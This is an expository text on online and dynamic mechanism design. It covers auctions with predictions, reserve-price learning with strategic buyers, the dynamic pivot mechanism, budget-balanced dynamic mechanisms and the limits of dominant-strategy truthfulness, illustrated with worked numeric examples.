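Honest bidding is a dominant strategy once a buyer has arrived, because her bid doesn't affect her price. But arriving on time is best only if she believes every ranking of the bidders is equally likely. If she were certain she valued the car most, she would do better to let 75 others go first. She would then win whenever the car was still unsold, which happens half the time, whereas her chance would be 1 in 150 if she came first.

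### Adding a prediction

A seller may have information from outside the auction, such as an estimate based on sales of similar cars. *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* gives Jane a prediction of the highest value among her bidders. She should be able to charge close to that value if the prediction is right, and still be sure of some revenue if it is badly wrong.

Its Three-Phase auction has a setting α between 0 and 1 that represents how far Jane trusts the prediction. Suppose there are 100 bidders and α is 0.5. If their stays don't overlap, the auction works as follows:

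1. Jane watches the first 25 bidders without selling.
2. She offers the car to the next 50 at the predicted value, or at the highest bid so far if that is greater.
3. If nobody has bought it, she offers it to the last 25 at the highest bid so far.

If the prediction is right, then half the time the highest bidder arrives in the second phase and pays her full value, so Jane can expect to earn at least 50% of the highest value.

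If the prediction is too high, nobody buys in the second phase, but Jane still raises the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder is among the first 75 and the highest is among the last 25. The probability of this is about 0.75 × 0.25, or 19%. If the prediction is too low, she raises at least the second-highest value when the second-highest bidder is among the first 25 and the highest is among the last 75, which is equally likely.

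In general, the auction guarantees a share α of the highest value if the prediction is right and (1 − α²)/4 of the second-highest value if it is wrong.

| α | Share of highest value if the prediction is right | Share of second-highest value if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Jane could instead flip a coin between trusting the prediction completely and ignoring it. That would also secure 50% of the highest value if the prediction were right, but only 12.5% of the second-highest value if it were wrong.

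Overlapping stays make the payments harder to calculate, because a bidder might wait for the price to fall. Suppose the prediction is 8,000 dollars and the highest bid from anyone who has left is 5,000. Kate values the car at 9,000 and can stay from the second phase into the third. If she expected to pay 8,000, she would report a lower value and buy the car in the third phase for 5,000. To prevent this, the auction calculates what would have happened without her. She pays 5,000 if she could have bought the car at that price by waiting, and 8,000 if somebody else would have taken it first. The winner receives the car only at her reported departure, so nobody gains by claiming to stay longer than she can.

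Other auctions in a broad family can improve on this trade-off by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of bidders grows. In these auctions, the seller can refuse to sell to a bidder, set the price at an earlier bid, or set it at the greater of an earlier bid and the prediction. An auction that sets prices in other ways might do better.

The auction is also sensitive to small prediction errors. If the prediction is 101 and the highest value is 100, nobody buys in the second phase. An adjusted version multiplies the prediction by a factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, Jane would ask for about 91 and still sell. The guarantee depends on q, the ratio of the smaller to the larger of the prediction and the highest value. If q is at least γ, this version guarantees αγq of the highest value. For bad predictions, the guarantee is the same as before.

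### Learning while serving many customers

The approach also works for several identical items. Eden, Feldman and Vardi (2019), in *Truthful Secretaries with Budgets*, explain how Hajiaghayi and colleagues handled bidders who want one item each. The seller watches a first group, sells it some of the items, and uses its bids to price the rest. The first group's price is never above the later one, and everyone in the group who values an item above that price gets one, so no one in the group gains by waiting.

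A bidder who wants many items might still wait, even if the later price is higher, because she might get more of them. To prevent this, Eden and colleagues charge each later bidder the price she would have faced in the first group and give her no more than she would have received there. Their auction also allows for private budgets. It guarantees a constant share of the best possible revenue when no single bidder makes up much of the market.

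A seller can also learn which mechanism to use. In *Truth and Regret in Online Scheduling* (2017), by Chawla, Devanur and colleagues, a cloud computing provider has several truthful mechanisms, such as one rule at different prices, and wants to do nearly as well as the best of them. Switching between them can break truthfulness, because a client might influence when the provider switches or what it switches to.

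Chawla and colleagues require that each client's schedule and price depend only on clients who arrived earlier. When the provider switches to a new mechanism, it takes some time to finish existing jobs and adjust its schedule. Clients then have no reason to lie about their jobs' value, length, arrival or deadline. The provider loses a limited amount of value at each switch, and it switches rarely enough that its average loss per period approaches zero over time.

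### A buyer who comes back

So far, each bidder has wanted to buy in only one sale. But websites sell advertising space to the same advertisers thousands of times a day, usually through second-price auctions with a reserve price. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) observe that many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the reserve price alone determines the revenue.

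Suppose an advertiser values each of 10,000 ads at 1 dollar, but the website selling them doesn't know this. The website starts with a price of 1 dollar and lowers it by about 1% each time the advertiser refuses. An advertiser who accepted any price up to her value would pay 1 dollar every time. But each refusal lowers all later prices, so she gains the most by refusing about 460 ads and then buying the rest for about 1 cent each. The website earns about 100 dollars instead of 10,000.

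Standard learning algorithms don't prevent this. They aim for low regret, which means the seller earns nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual decisions. If the buyer refuses everything above 1 cent, the best fixed price in hindsight is 1 cent, so the algorithm appears to have done well. The faster it learns, the sooner she gets the low price. Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

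They prove that this loss can't become small relative to the number of sales unless the buyer cares less about later purchases than earlier ones. The seller announces its algorithm in advance, so the buyer can work out what each pattern of accepting and refusing will get her and at what price. In effect, she chooses from a menu at the start, as she would in a single sale by a seller who knows nothing about her. The seller can't profit from what it learns later, because she already took into account how the algorithm would use it.

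A seller can learn more easily from an impatient buyer. If each ad is worth only 90% as much to the advertiser as the one before, she refuses about nine times and then accepts a price of about 91 cents. Amin and colleagues argue that many advertisers are impatient, since an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release.

If the buyer's value varies from one sale to the next, Amin and colleagues have the seller alternate between testing prices and charging the one that performed best. Decisions in the charging rounds don't affect later prices, so the buyer has no reason to lie in them. The seller makes the testing rounds longer than an honest buyer would require, so that the buyer has to give up more good purchases to influence the result.

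*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) gives a better method for a buyer with a fixed value, designed to discourage her from refusing prices below that value. Its strategic regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible, but it still requires the buyer to be impatient.

Amin and colleagues note that the problem disappears if every buyer is new and the seller sets prices using only previous buyers' decisions. The seller then learns from a buyer's decision only after setting her price. This also assumes that she can't wait for others to bring the price down.

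### Reserve prices with several bidders

Competition gives a seller more protection. In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) study a series of second-price auctions in which each bidder's value stays the same. If the seller already knows the distribution of values, and it meets a standard regularity condition, the seller's best policy is to keep the reserve price constant rather than adjust it based on what early bids reveal about individual bidders.

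A seller who doesn't know the distribution of bidders' values can earn more by learning from their bids. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's model, the items are either all of a high type or all of a low type, and only the bidders know which. The seller starts with one reserve price and raises it permanently if anyone bids above a fixed threshold. In their numerical examples, this earned up to 23% more than the best constant reserve.

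A bidder with a high value has some reason to bid below the threshold, since crossing it may raise the reserve and so what she pays later. But bidding low helps her only if nobody else bids above the threshold. Suppose each of ten bidders has a 20% chance of a value above the threshold. If one hides a high value and the others are honest, the reserve stays low only about 13% of the time. With 30 bidders, it stays low less than 0.2% of the time.

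The mechanism is therefore only approximately truthful. If the others are honest, a bidder can expect to gain at most a small amount per auction by lying. This is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, and Kanoria and Nazerzadeh assume that bidders won't lie for so little.

Sellers have other ways to limit the influence of each bid. In a large experiment at Yahoo, Ostrovsky and Schwarz estimated the distribution of values without the highest bid from each auction. This reduces the winner's reason to shade her bid, but a bidder who expects to come second still affects the estimate. A seller can also pool data from many kinds of ads, so that each advertiser has little effect on the estimate. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh warn that the pooled data may lead to the wrong reserve price for each kind of ad.

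In one-shot sales, the remedy was to compute each bidder's price from only the other bids. In a repeated auction, this rule stops Kate's bids from raising her own reserve, but they can still raise Leo's. If a higher reserve keeps Leo out of the next auction, Kate no longer has to outbid him, so she may have a reason to bid above her true value.

### When a high report raises hopes

Even someone who comes only once can be hurt by her own report if it changes what the planner expects from later arrivals. Alex Gershkov and Benny Moldovanu analysed this problem in a 2009 article on learning about the future, in which a planner wants to give goods to the people who value them most and has to decide about each person on arrival.

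Suppose Jane has one concert ticket and expects two customers, one after the other. She must give each customer an answer and settle any payment before that customer leaves. She knows that the town is either modest, with customers' values for the ticket spread evenly between 0 and 30, or rich, with values spread evenly between 35 and 85.

If the first customer reports 20, Jane concludes that the town is modest and that the next customer will value the ticket at 15 on average, so she sells it now. If the first customer reports 40, she concludes that the town is rich and that the next customer will value the ticket at 60 on average, so she keeps it. A customer who values the ticket at 40 therefore loses it by being honest and could get it by reporting 20. The rule isn't monotone, so no price that Jane sets on the spot can make it truthful.

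If both customers came at once, Jane could compare their bids and wouldn't need to know what kind of town it was. If they came separately but she already knew the kind of town, she could offer the first customer a fixed price of 15 or 60, and honesty would be a dominant strategy. The difficulty arises only when she has to learn about later customers from earlier ones.

Learning from a customer's report does no harm if the report changes the seller's estimate of later values by a small enough amount. Suppose Jane estimates the next customer's value as 15 plus half of what the first customer reports. She waits if the report is 20, because her estimate is then 25, and sells if it is 40, because her estimate is then 35. She sells whenever the report is at least 30, which is a monotone rule, and charging the first customer 30 when she sells makes it truthful. With a single item and one later customer,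 this works whenever an extra dollar in the report raises the estimate by less than a dollar.

Jane could also delay the first customer's payment and charge her whatever the second customer reports. In the rich town, a first customer who valued the ticket at 40 but reported 20 would get the ticket and pay 60 on average, so she would expect to lose 20 by lying. But if the second customer valued the ticket at 35, the lie would gain her 5. Honesty is then best on average if the second customer is also honest, but it is no longer a dominant strategy.

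## How do Groves payments work when values change over time?

Most of the agents discussed so far knew what they wanted when they arrived, so one report was enough. But a firm that leases a radio licence may learn the licence's value only by using it, and a researcher's need for a shared computer can disappear suddenly. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends pivot payments to agents whose information keeps changing.

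### A new report every period

In the model, each agent i has a private state θᵢ,ₜ in each period t. The state determines how much the agent currently values each possible decision and how likely each later state is. The agents report their states, the mechanism makes a decision and collects payments, and the states then change at random.

The probabilities of these changes depend on both the current state and the decision. For example, a firm learns about a licence only if it gets to use it. Everyone knows the probabilities, and knowing one agent's state doesn't help anyone infer another's. Everyone discounts the future by the same factor δ. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

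This model already covers arrivals. Before an agent arrives, it is in an inactive state and places no value on any decision. A customer who walks into a café at three leaves her inactive state at three, and only she observes the change. If she waits until four to ask for a connection, she has falsely reported an inactive state for an hour. Agents can report any state, so the mechanism doesn't need to assume that they can't claim to arrive earlier or leave later than they do. But the planner must know who might arrive and how likely each arrival is.

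### What an agent costs the others

Let W(θₜ) be the highest expected total value, from period t onwards, that the mechanism can achieve for all the agents. Let W₋ᵢ(θₜ) be the highest total it could achieve for the others if agent i were absent. Agent i's marginal contribution is the difference:

Mᵢ(θₜ) = W(θₜ) − W₋ᵢ(θₜ).

In a one-off decision, pivot payments leave each agent with exactly its marginal contribution. Bergemann and Välimäki spread this gain over time, so that agent i's gain in period t is

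mᵢ(θₜ) = Mᵢ(θₜ) − δE[Mᵢ(θₜ₊₁)].

The agent's payment is the value it gets from the current decision minus mᵢ. If a is the efficient decision and a₋ᵢ is the decision that would be best for the others without agent i, this works out to

pᵢ(θₜ) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ [vⱼ(θⱼ,ₜ, a₋ᵢ) − vⱼ(θⱼ,ₜ, a)] + δ(E[W₋ᵢ(θₜ₊₁) | a₋ᵢ] − E[W₋ᵢ(θₜ₊₁) | a]).

The sum is what the others lose immediately because of the agent. The remaining term is the loss in their expected future value, calculated as if the agent left for good after the current period. If the agent stays longer, its later payments cover any further harm it causes.

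### Three jobs and one computer

Suppose Kate, Leo and Mia each have one job for a shared computer, which can run one job an hour. The jobs are worth 100, 80 and 60, and each loses 10% of its value for every hour it waits. The efficient order is Kate, Leo, Mia.

Kate pays 13.40 because she delays Leo and Mia. Without her, they would get a total of 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 134, but with her they get 0.9 × 80 + 0.81 × 60 = 120.60. If only one hour were for sale, she would pay 80, because Leo would lose his chance. In the second hour, Leo delays Mia's job, which lowers its value from 60 to 54, so he pays 6. Mia pays nothing because she delays nobody.

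For any number of jobs, ranked from most to least valuable, the owner of job i pays

pᵢ = (1 − δ)(vᵢ₊₁ + δvᵢ₊₂ + δ²vᵢ₊₃ + …).

The table shows what happens if Kate waits an hour before reporting, or if Leo exaggerates to get ahead of her. Payments are in dollars at the time of service, and the last column gives each gain discounted to the first hour.

| Report | Hour of service | Payment | Gain |
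|---|---|---|---|
| Kate is honest | First | 13.40 | 86.60 |
| Kate reports an hour late | Second | 6.00 | 84.60 |
| Leo is honest | Second | 6.00 | 66.60 |
| Leo reports 110 | First | 15.40 | 64.60 |

Kate's price falls if she waits, as the price did in Jane's original ice cream auction. But the lower price saves her only 8 after discounting, while the delay reduces the value she gets by 10. Either lie puts Leo's job ahead of Kate's, which lowers the total value by 2, and the liar bears the whole loss.

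An ordinary ascending auction held every hour gives the same result in this case. Once Kate and Leo have finished, Mia will get the computer for nothing, so if only she and Leo are left, she will pay at most 60 − 54 = 6 to go an hour earlier. Leo knows that if he loses the first hour, he can win the second for 6 and gain 74, which is worth 66.60 now. He therefore bids up to 80 − 66.60 = 13.40 for the first hour, and Kate outbids him.

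The auction can fail if someone has more than one job. Suppose Kate has a new job worth 100 every hour, and Leo has a single job worth 80. The computer should always run Kate's jobs, and under the dynamic pivot mechanism she pays 8 an hour for delaying Leo's. In an ascending auction, however, Leo would bid up to 80 every hour if he expected never to win, so Kate would gain 20 an hour, worth 200 in total. If she let him win once, he would leave, and having the computer to herself from the next hour would be worth 900 to her. She therefore lets Leo's job go first, even though it is less valuable.

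### Why honesty is best in every period

To prove that agents should be honest, Bergemann and Välimäki only have to show that no agent gains by lying in one period and reporting honestly afterwards, because if no such lie benefits an agent, a longer series of lies won't either.

Suppose agent i reports r, which leads to the decision a(r), and the others are honest. From the next period on, the agent expects to receive its marginal contribution. Adding this to its value from the decision and subtracting the payment gives

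Σⱼ vⱼ(θⱼ,ₜ, a(r)) + δE[W(θₜ₊₁) | a(r)] − W₋ᵢ(θₜ),

where the sum now includes agent i. The first two terms are the total value of making the decision a(r) now and following the best plan afterwards. An honest report leads to the decision that maximizes this total, and the agent can't affect the last term.

The argument works whatever states the other agents are in, so honesty is best even for an agent who knows those states. But an agent may regret an honest report after an unexpected event in a later period, which is why the mechanism is only periodic ex post incentive compatible. Honesty also isn't a dominant strategy, because the argument assumes that the others report honestly.

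No agent can gain by leaving for good at any point. The planner also doesn't have to commit to later decisions in advance, because the efficient plan will still be efficient when the time comes. By contrast, a seller who wants to maximize revenue over time usually needs to be able to make such commitments.

### Is this the only way to charge?

The planner could charge agents at other times, for example by asking for a deposit at the start or adding part of today's charge, with interest, to a later bill. Yoon describes the whole family of dynamic Groves mechanisms, in which an agent's expected total payment equals a term the agent can't affect minus the expected total value to everyone else. This formula doesn't determine when the agent pays.

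Bergemann and Välimäki narrow the family to a single mechanism by adding an efficient-exit condition, under which an agent that can no longer affect any current or future decision neither pays nor receives anything. They also assume that preferences are diverse enough that any agent might value nothing from now on, or might value one particular decision today, by any amount, and nothing later. The dynamic pivot mechanism is then the only efficient mechanism that is periodic ex post incentive compatible, never makes an agent better off leaving, and satisfies the efficient-exit condition.

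The proof relies mostly on short-lived agents. Suppose the planner charged 10 for the first hour on the computer instead of 13.40 and planned to collect the rest later. Someone whose job was worth 12 only in the first hour could pretend to be Kate, pay 10, and leave before the rest was due. If the planner instead charged 15, an honest person whose job was worth 14 only in the first hour would get the computer and lose 1.

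### Learning what a licence is worth

In the computer example, everyone knew their values at the start, so a mechanism that collected reports once could have found the same schedule. Bergemann and Välimäki also study a repeated auction in which bidders learn by winning. A single round of reports can't achieve the efficient outcome in that auction.

Suppose a government leases out one radio licence each year, and δ is 0.9. Alice knows that the licence is worth 60 a year to her. Bob thinks it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing to him, and he can find out only by using it for a year.

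Alice's expected value for the first year is higher than Bob's, which is 50. But Bob could try the licence for that year, then keep it if it is worth 100 to him and otherwise pass it to Alice. The expected total value is then 50 + 0.9 × (½ × 1,000 + ½ × 600) = 770, compared with 600 if Alice always has the licence.

Problems like this are called multi-armed bandits. The best policy calculates an index for each bidder and gives the licence to whoever has the highest one. The index is the highest average value per year, with later years discounted, that the bidder could expect by choosing when to give up the licence. Alice's index is 60. Bob's best policy is to stop after a year if the licence turns out to be worthless. With this policy, he expects a discounted value of 500 over the equivalent of 5.5 years, which gives an index of about 91. The calculation uses only information about Bob, so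 his index doesn't change while somebody else has the licence.

The winner pays (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ, and the losers pay nothing. Without Bob, Alice would get a total of 600, so Bob pays 60 for the first year. That is 10 more than he expects the year to be worth. But if the licence turns out to be worth 100, he will keep it and gain 40 in every later year, so his expected total gain is 170.

With two bidders, the winner always pays the other's current expected value. With more bidders, the price can be higher than any loser's expected value. Suppose Carol joins and knows the licence is worth 95 a year to her. Her index is the highest, so she wins. Without her, the others could try Bob and fall back on Alice, for a total of 770, so she pays 77 a year.

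A winner's own information doesn't affect the price, so if she discovers that the licence is worth more or less than she thought, she still pays the same amount as long as she keeps it.

### One bill for each customer

*On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism* (Yoon, 2015) describes two branches of the literature on dynamic mechanisms. In one, the agents stay the same and their information changes. In the other, agents come and go, but each agent's information is fixed. Parkes and Singh's online VCG mechanism belongs to the second branch, so each agent reports once and pays once.

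The agent pays as soon as the mechanism has made every decision that affects the agent, which may be before the agent leaves. Its payment is the value it reported for those decisions, minus the amount its arrival added to the expected total value. The mechanism forecasts this amount when the agent reports, whereas the delayed version has to simulate a world without the agent through the end of the day.

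Suppose Nina comes into a café at two and values its only connection from three to four at 5. There is a 50% chance that a rival who values the same hour at 8 will arrive at three. If the café has to answer Nina immediately, it should accept her, since her 5 is more than the 4 it can expect from the rival. Under the delayed mechanism, she would pay 8 if the rival came and nothing otherwise. Under online VCG, she immediately pays the average of those two amounts, 4, and gains 1.

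But Nina could do better by waiting until three to report. She would get nothing if the rival came and a free connection otherwise, for an expected gain of 2.50. Waiting would also raise the expected total value from 5 to 6.50, because the café would no longer turn away a customer willing to pay more.

Nina has no reason to wait if the café can stall, taking her request at two but deciding at three. The expected total value is then 6.50 with her and 4 without her, so she gains 2.50 by reporting at once. The café could already have chosen any decision she could bring about by reporting late. This is why Parkes and Singh require the mechanism to be able to stall.

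Reporting late also changes the forecasts used to calculate Nina's bill. It can lower the expected total value both with her and without her, but Parkes and Singh show that these effects cancel out on average.

Online VCG leaves Nina 2.50 better off whatever happens. If she gets the connection, she pays 2.50. If the rival gets it, the rival pays 5 and the café gives Nina 2.50. This protects her from bad luck, but someone who knew that the rival was coming could pretend to want the connection and collect 2.50. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, Nina would neither pay nor receive money in either case, so this trick wouldn't work.

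### Agents who are temporarily out of reach

Ruggiero Cavallo, Parkes and Singh brought the two branches together by studying agents who sometimes can't communicate or pay. These include agents who haven't arrived yet, agents who have left, and agents who lose contact for a while and come back in a different state.

While an agent is out of reach, the planner relies on a forecast based on its last report. Suppose a researcher at a remote field station reported that an hour on the shared computer was worth 100 to her, and each day there is a 10% chance that she stops needing it. After two days of silence, the planner expects the hour to be worth 81 to her. If the computer could run her job without further contact, the planner would now choose a job worth 85 over hers.

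The researcher can't pay while she is out of reach, so the mechanism settles her account when she is back in contact. She then receives or pays whatever leaves her with her expected marginal contribution. She has no reason to pretend that her connection is down, because the planner would then have to rely on a forecast instead of her actual state, and she benefits when the planner makes better decisions. But the planner has to be able to collect from her when she returns.

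In 2006, the same researchers compared two kinds of payment for agents who are always in contact. Bergemann and Välimäki describe the trade-off. If the planner pays every agent the full value that the others receive, each agent always wants to stay, but the payments are very large. In the computer example, the planner would have to pay out twice the total value of 220.60. The pivot-like version costs less, but guarantees only that agents expect to gain when they first join. The dynamic pivot mechanism also makes them willing to stay at every later point.

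### Where the money comes from

Bergemann and Välimäki show that no agent ever receives money under their mechanism, so the planner never needs outside funds. Their result assumes that the planner could make the same decisions without the agent, which isn't true if the agent supplies the goods. Yoon points out that the mechanism can run a deficit when a buyer and a seller trade repeatedly. As in a single trade with pivot payments, each of them receives the whole gain from trade, so someone else has to contribute that amount.

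Yoon's remedy is to charge both traders a fee at the start. The fee can't be more than a trader in the worst starting position expects to gain, or that trader would refuse to take part. In a single trade, a buyer with a low value expects to gain little. But if values keep changing and the traders are patient enough, a bad start hardly matters. Each could then pay a fee worth nearly the whole gain from trade, and the two fees would more than cover the expected deficit.

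The result requires that there are finitely many states, that an agent in any state can eventually reach any other, and that the planner's decisions don't affect how states change. It can fail under the diverse preferences that Bergemann and Välimäki assume for their uniqueness theorem, because an agent who might never value anything again can't be charged a fee.

### Passing the money between agents

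*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) describes a mechanism that balances the budget exactly by having the agents pay one another. Each agent is paid the expected value that the agent's report creates for the others, as in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism for one-off decisions. When reports come one after another, simple versions of this idea give agents new reasons to lie.

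Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost that is equally likely to be 30 or 60. She knows the cost and reports it today. Tomorrow, the buyer will learn the item's value to him, which has an 80% chance of being 80 and a 20% chance of being 40. They should trade unless the cost is 60 and the value is 40.

If the planner sticks to its original beliefs about the seller, it charges the buyer the cost that his report would impose on her on average. He pays 45 if he reports a value of 80, and 15 if he reports 40. But he sees the seller's report before making his own. If her cost is 60 and the item is worth 40 to him, he loses 15 by reporting honestly. By reporting 80 he gets the item and loses only 5, even though the item costs her 20 more than it is worth to him.

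The planner can fix this by updating its beliefs and charging the buyer the seller's reported cost whenever they trade. To balance the budget, it might simply give this money to the seller, in addition to paying her the expected value that her report creates for the buyer. Now she has a reason to lie, because she can manipulate the planner's beliefs about her cost:

| Seller whose true cost is 30 | Reports 30 | Reports 60 |
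|---|---|---|
| Payment for the buyer's expected value | 72 | 64 |
| Her expected cost | −30 | −24 |
| Expected money from the buyer's charge | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 72 | 88 |

Athey and Segal instead charge the buyer only for the change that his report makes to the seller's expected cost. If the seller reports a cost of 60, the planner expects a cost of 48, since there is an 80% chance that they will trade. If the buyer then reports a value of 80, the expected cost rises to 60 and he pays 12. If he reports 40, it falls to zero and he receives 48. Trading still costs him 60 more than not trading, so he has the right incentive to report honestly.

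If the buyer is honest, these payments average zero, whatever the seller reported. The third row of the table therefore disappears, and the seller gains 42 by being honest and 40 by lying. The same idea works over many periods, because honest reports don't change a correct forecast on average. The agents' information must be independent, because if the seller knew more than the planner about what the buyer would report, the payments might no longer average zero for her.

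### Trading on each other's reports

*A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) shows that Athey and Segal's balanced mechanism can be fragile with three or more agents. In its example, Blue and Red each have a 50% chance of turning out to be keen on a project. The project will be worth 4 to each of them if they are keen and 1 if they aren't, and it will cost Green 6, so it should go ahead only if both are keen. Before the decision, Blue and Red repeatedly report how likely they are to be keen, and a large group of others shares the cost of the payments.

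If Red is keen, Blue being keen too makes the project go ahead, which leaves everyone except Blue worse off by a total of 2. The mechanism therefore charges Blue for raising his reported probability, at a rate of 2 times Red's previous report, and pays him at the same rate for lowering it. In effect, each of them can buy and sell probability at a price set by the other.

If Red and Blue each expect the other to be honest, neither expects the price to change, so they have nothing to gain from trading. But if Red reports a probability of zero, Blue can report 100% for free, whatever his true probability. Csóka shows that honesty is weakly dominated here, because reporting 100% after the other has reported zero is never worse than reporting honestly and is sometimes better.

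Suppose there are two rounds, and both participants report zero in the first and 100% in the second. Each receives 0.50 for lowering the first report and pays nothing to raise it again. The project then always goes ahead, which is worth another 2.50 to each on average. Each gains nearly 3, compared with 1 from honest reporting. The total value of the decision falls from 0.50 to −1.

Blue and Red don't need an agreement, because once one starts, the other gains by joining in. Csóka also finds that a little private information about what the other will report can destroy the honest equilibrium.

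Csóka fixes this by updating the reports one at a time and calculating each payment using the latest reports from the others. Averaging the payments over every possible order makes Blue and Red buy and sell at the same price when they move up and down together, so they can't profit from the cycle. Csóka also changes who pays. If Blue's report raises Red's expected value by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays 15, of which Green gets 5 and Blue gets 10. In Athey and Segal's version, all the others would share the cost of Blue's 10 equally.

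An honest agent is then guaranteed a certain expected payoff, whatever the others do. These guaranteed payoffs add up to the highest total value that all the agents together can achieve, so nothing is left for a colluding group to gain at the others' expense.

Csóka's mechanism still requires the planner to know every agent's initial state. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) removes this requirement for a related class of mechanisms, but agents get lower guarantees. The paper's mechanism achieves about 87% of the highest possible total value when agents repeatedly share a single good and their values change over time.

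## Why does truth-telling stop being dominant when agents can react to one another?

Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, honesty is best only if the other agents are honest too. One reason is that agents who report repeatedly can respond to one another's earlier reports. Such responses can make honesty a mistake even in a series of second-price auctions.

### Two auctions on successive days

Suppose a seller auctions one painting on Monday and another on Tuesday, each in a second-price auction, and announces the bids at the end of each day. Each painting is worth 10 to Alice and 6 to Bob. Bob bids 6 on Monday. On Tuesday he bids 20 if Alice bid at least 6 on Monday, and 0 otherwise.

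If Alice bids 10 on both days, she wins on Monday for 6 and loses on Tuesday, for a total gain of 4. If she bids 5 on Monday, she loses that day but gets Tuesday's painting for free and gains 10.

Alice's bid never affects the price she faces on the same day, so each auction satisfies own-report independence. But Bob remembers her Monday bid, and his reaction to it affects the price she faces on Tuesday, even if the seller leaves her own bids out of the calculation.

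The same problem arises in a single auction if people bid in turn. In an example from *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022), the later bidders bid 9 if the first bidder bids 10, and 0 otherwise. A first bidder who values the item at 10 does better by bidding 11 than by bidding truthfully, because she then wins the item and pays nothing instead of 9.

The original definition of dominance treats the others' reports, r₋ᵢ, as fixed. In an open mechanism, agents learn something about earlier reports before making their own. Each of them then has a strategy, which specifies a report for everything the agent might have seen. Honesty is dominant only if

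uᵢ(honest, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every alternative strategy sᵢ and every combination of strategies s₋ᵢ that the others might use, including Bob's.

Parkes gives a similar example for Jane's repaired ice cream auction. As before, Kate, Leo and Mia value a cone at 100, 80 and 60, and Mia comes for the second hour only. If bids are public, Mia could bid 1,000 if she sees that Kate bid 100, and 60 otherwise. Kate then pays 80 if she is honest, because she can no longer win the second cone for less, but only 60 if she bids 90. (Parkes's text prints 60 for both cases, but the auction's own rule gives 80 for the first.)

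### What later bidders may see

Parkes's remedy is a closed mechanism, which reveals nothing about earlier reports. Keeping bids secret is not enough, because Bob can tell from Monday's result whether Alice bid more than his 6. He can then follow almost the same strategy by bidding 20 after a loss and 0 after a win. To prevent this, the seller would have to collect the bids for both days before announcing Monday's result.

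Jane has the same difficulty, because Mia can see who is eating the first cone. If Mia bids 1,000 when Kate has the first cone and 60 when Leo has it, Kate pays 80 if she reports on time and 60 if she comes an hour late.

Truth-telling can also remain dominant if reactions come too late to change an agent's outcome or price. If the seller posts a price before Alice arrives and she buys at once, nothing Bob does afterwards can change what she gets or pays. Reporting only once is not enough. Kate reports once, but her price remains open until she leaves, so Mia can still change it. Reactions cannot affect an agent who reports once and doesn't come back if the mechanism settles both its outcome and its price before anyone can respond.

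A seller can sometimes reveal part of what has happened and still keep truth-telling dominant. In *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, Wang and Zheng (2025) study mechanisms in which agents reveal their types in stages while learning about one another. They prove that truth-telling stays dominant if and only if the mechanism is reaction-proof, meaning that when an agent learns something and immediately changes its report in response, the change never gives anyone else a reason to lie.

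They apply this test to an auction in which the price rises in steps. Suppose the price is 2, and Alice, who values the painting at 3, must choose whether to stay in. Bob will choose after seeing what she does. If she stays, he will stay until the price reaches 10, so she gets nothing. If she leaves, he will leave too, and the auctioneer will pick one of them at random to buy the painting for 2. Alice then has a 50% chance of gaining 1, so she does better to leave.

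Wang and Zheng show that truth-telling remains dominant if the auctioneer reveals everything that happened at earlier prices, as well as choices at the current price once two bidders have chosen to stay. Revealing anything more would destroy dominance. If Alice is staying when current choices are revealed, at least one other bidder has also chosen to stay without knowing her choice. Alice would therefore have lost by leaving, so no later reaction can make her regret staying.

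*Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) similarly obtains a dominant-strategy version of the ascending auction by having bidders move simultaneously in each round. This works within one sale, but it doesn't stop Bob from reacting in Tuesday's sale to what happened in Monday's.

### What an honest agent still has to assume

If the other agents are honest, they don't react. An honest Bob bids 6 on Tuesday whatever happened on Monday, so Alice gains 8 by being honest and only 4 by bidding 5 on Monday. *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding* (2008) shows that truth-telling remains optimal when the other agents are honest in every Groves mechanism where agents report one after another.

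When agents' information also changes over time, Bergemann and Välimäki use periodic ex post incentive compatibility. Let Vᵢ(θₜ₊₁) be agent i's expected gain from the next period onwards if everyone reports honestly. With a(·) as the decision rule and δ as the discount factor, the condition is

vᵢ(θᵢ,ₜ, a(θₜ)) − pᵢ(θₜ) + δE[Vᵢ(θₜ₊₁) | a(θₜ)] ≥ vᵢ(θᵢ,ₜ, a(r, θ₋ᵢ,ₜ)) − pᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ,ₜ) + δE[Vᵢ(θₜ₊₁) | a(r, θ₋ᵢ,ₜ)]

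for every agent, every period, every current state θₜ and every alternative report r. It must hold after any history of reports, even one in which agents have lied.

The assumption that others will be honest matters even when nobody learns anything new. If Alice's and Bob's values stay the same, the dynamic pivot mechanism for the two paintings is just the pair of second-price auctions. Agents in Bergemann and Välimäki's model can also see all past reports, so Bob can use the same strategy.

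Even when everyone is honest, an agent can regret reporting truthfully, because the condition only requires truth-telling to be best on average over later events. In the earlier licence example, Bob gains on average by paying 60 to try the licence for a year. But half the time the licence turns out to be worthless, leaving him 60 worse off than if he had reported no interest.

### Agreeing on the forecast

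The expectation in the condition must also be correct. Suppose Jane has one ticket, which she can sell today or tomorrow, and a day's delay reduces its value to everyone by 10%. Nina values it at 5 and can wait. Jane believes there is a 50% chance that a buyer who values it at 8 will come tomorrow.

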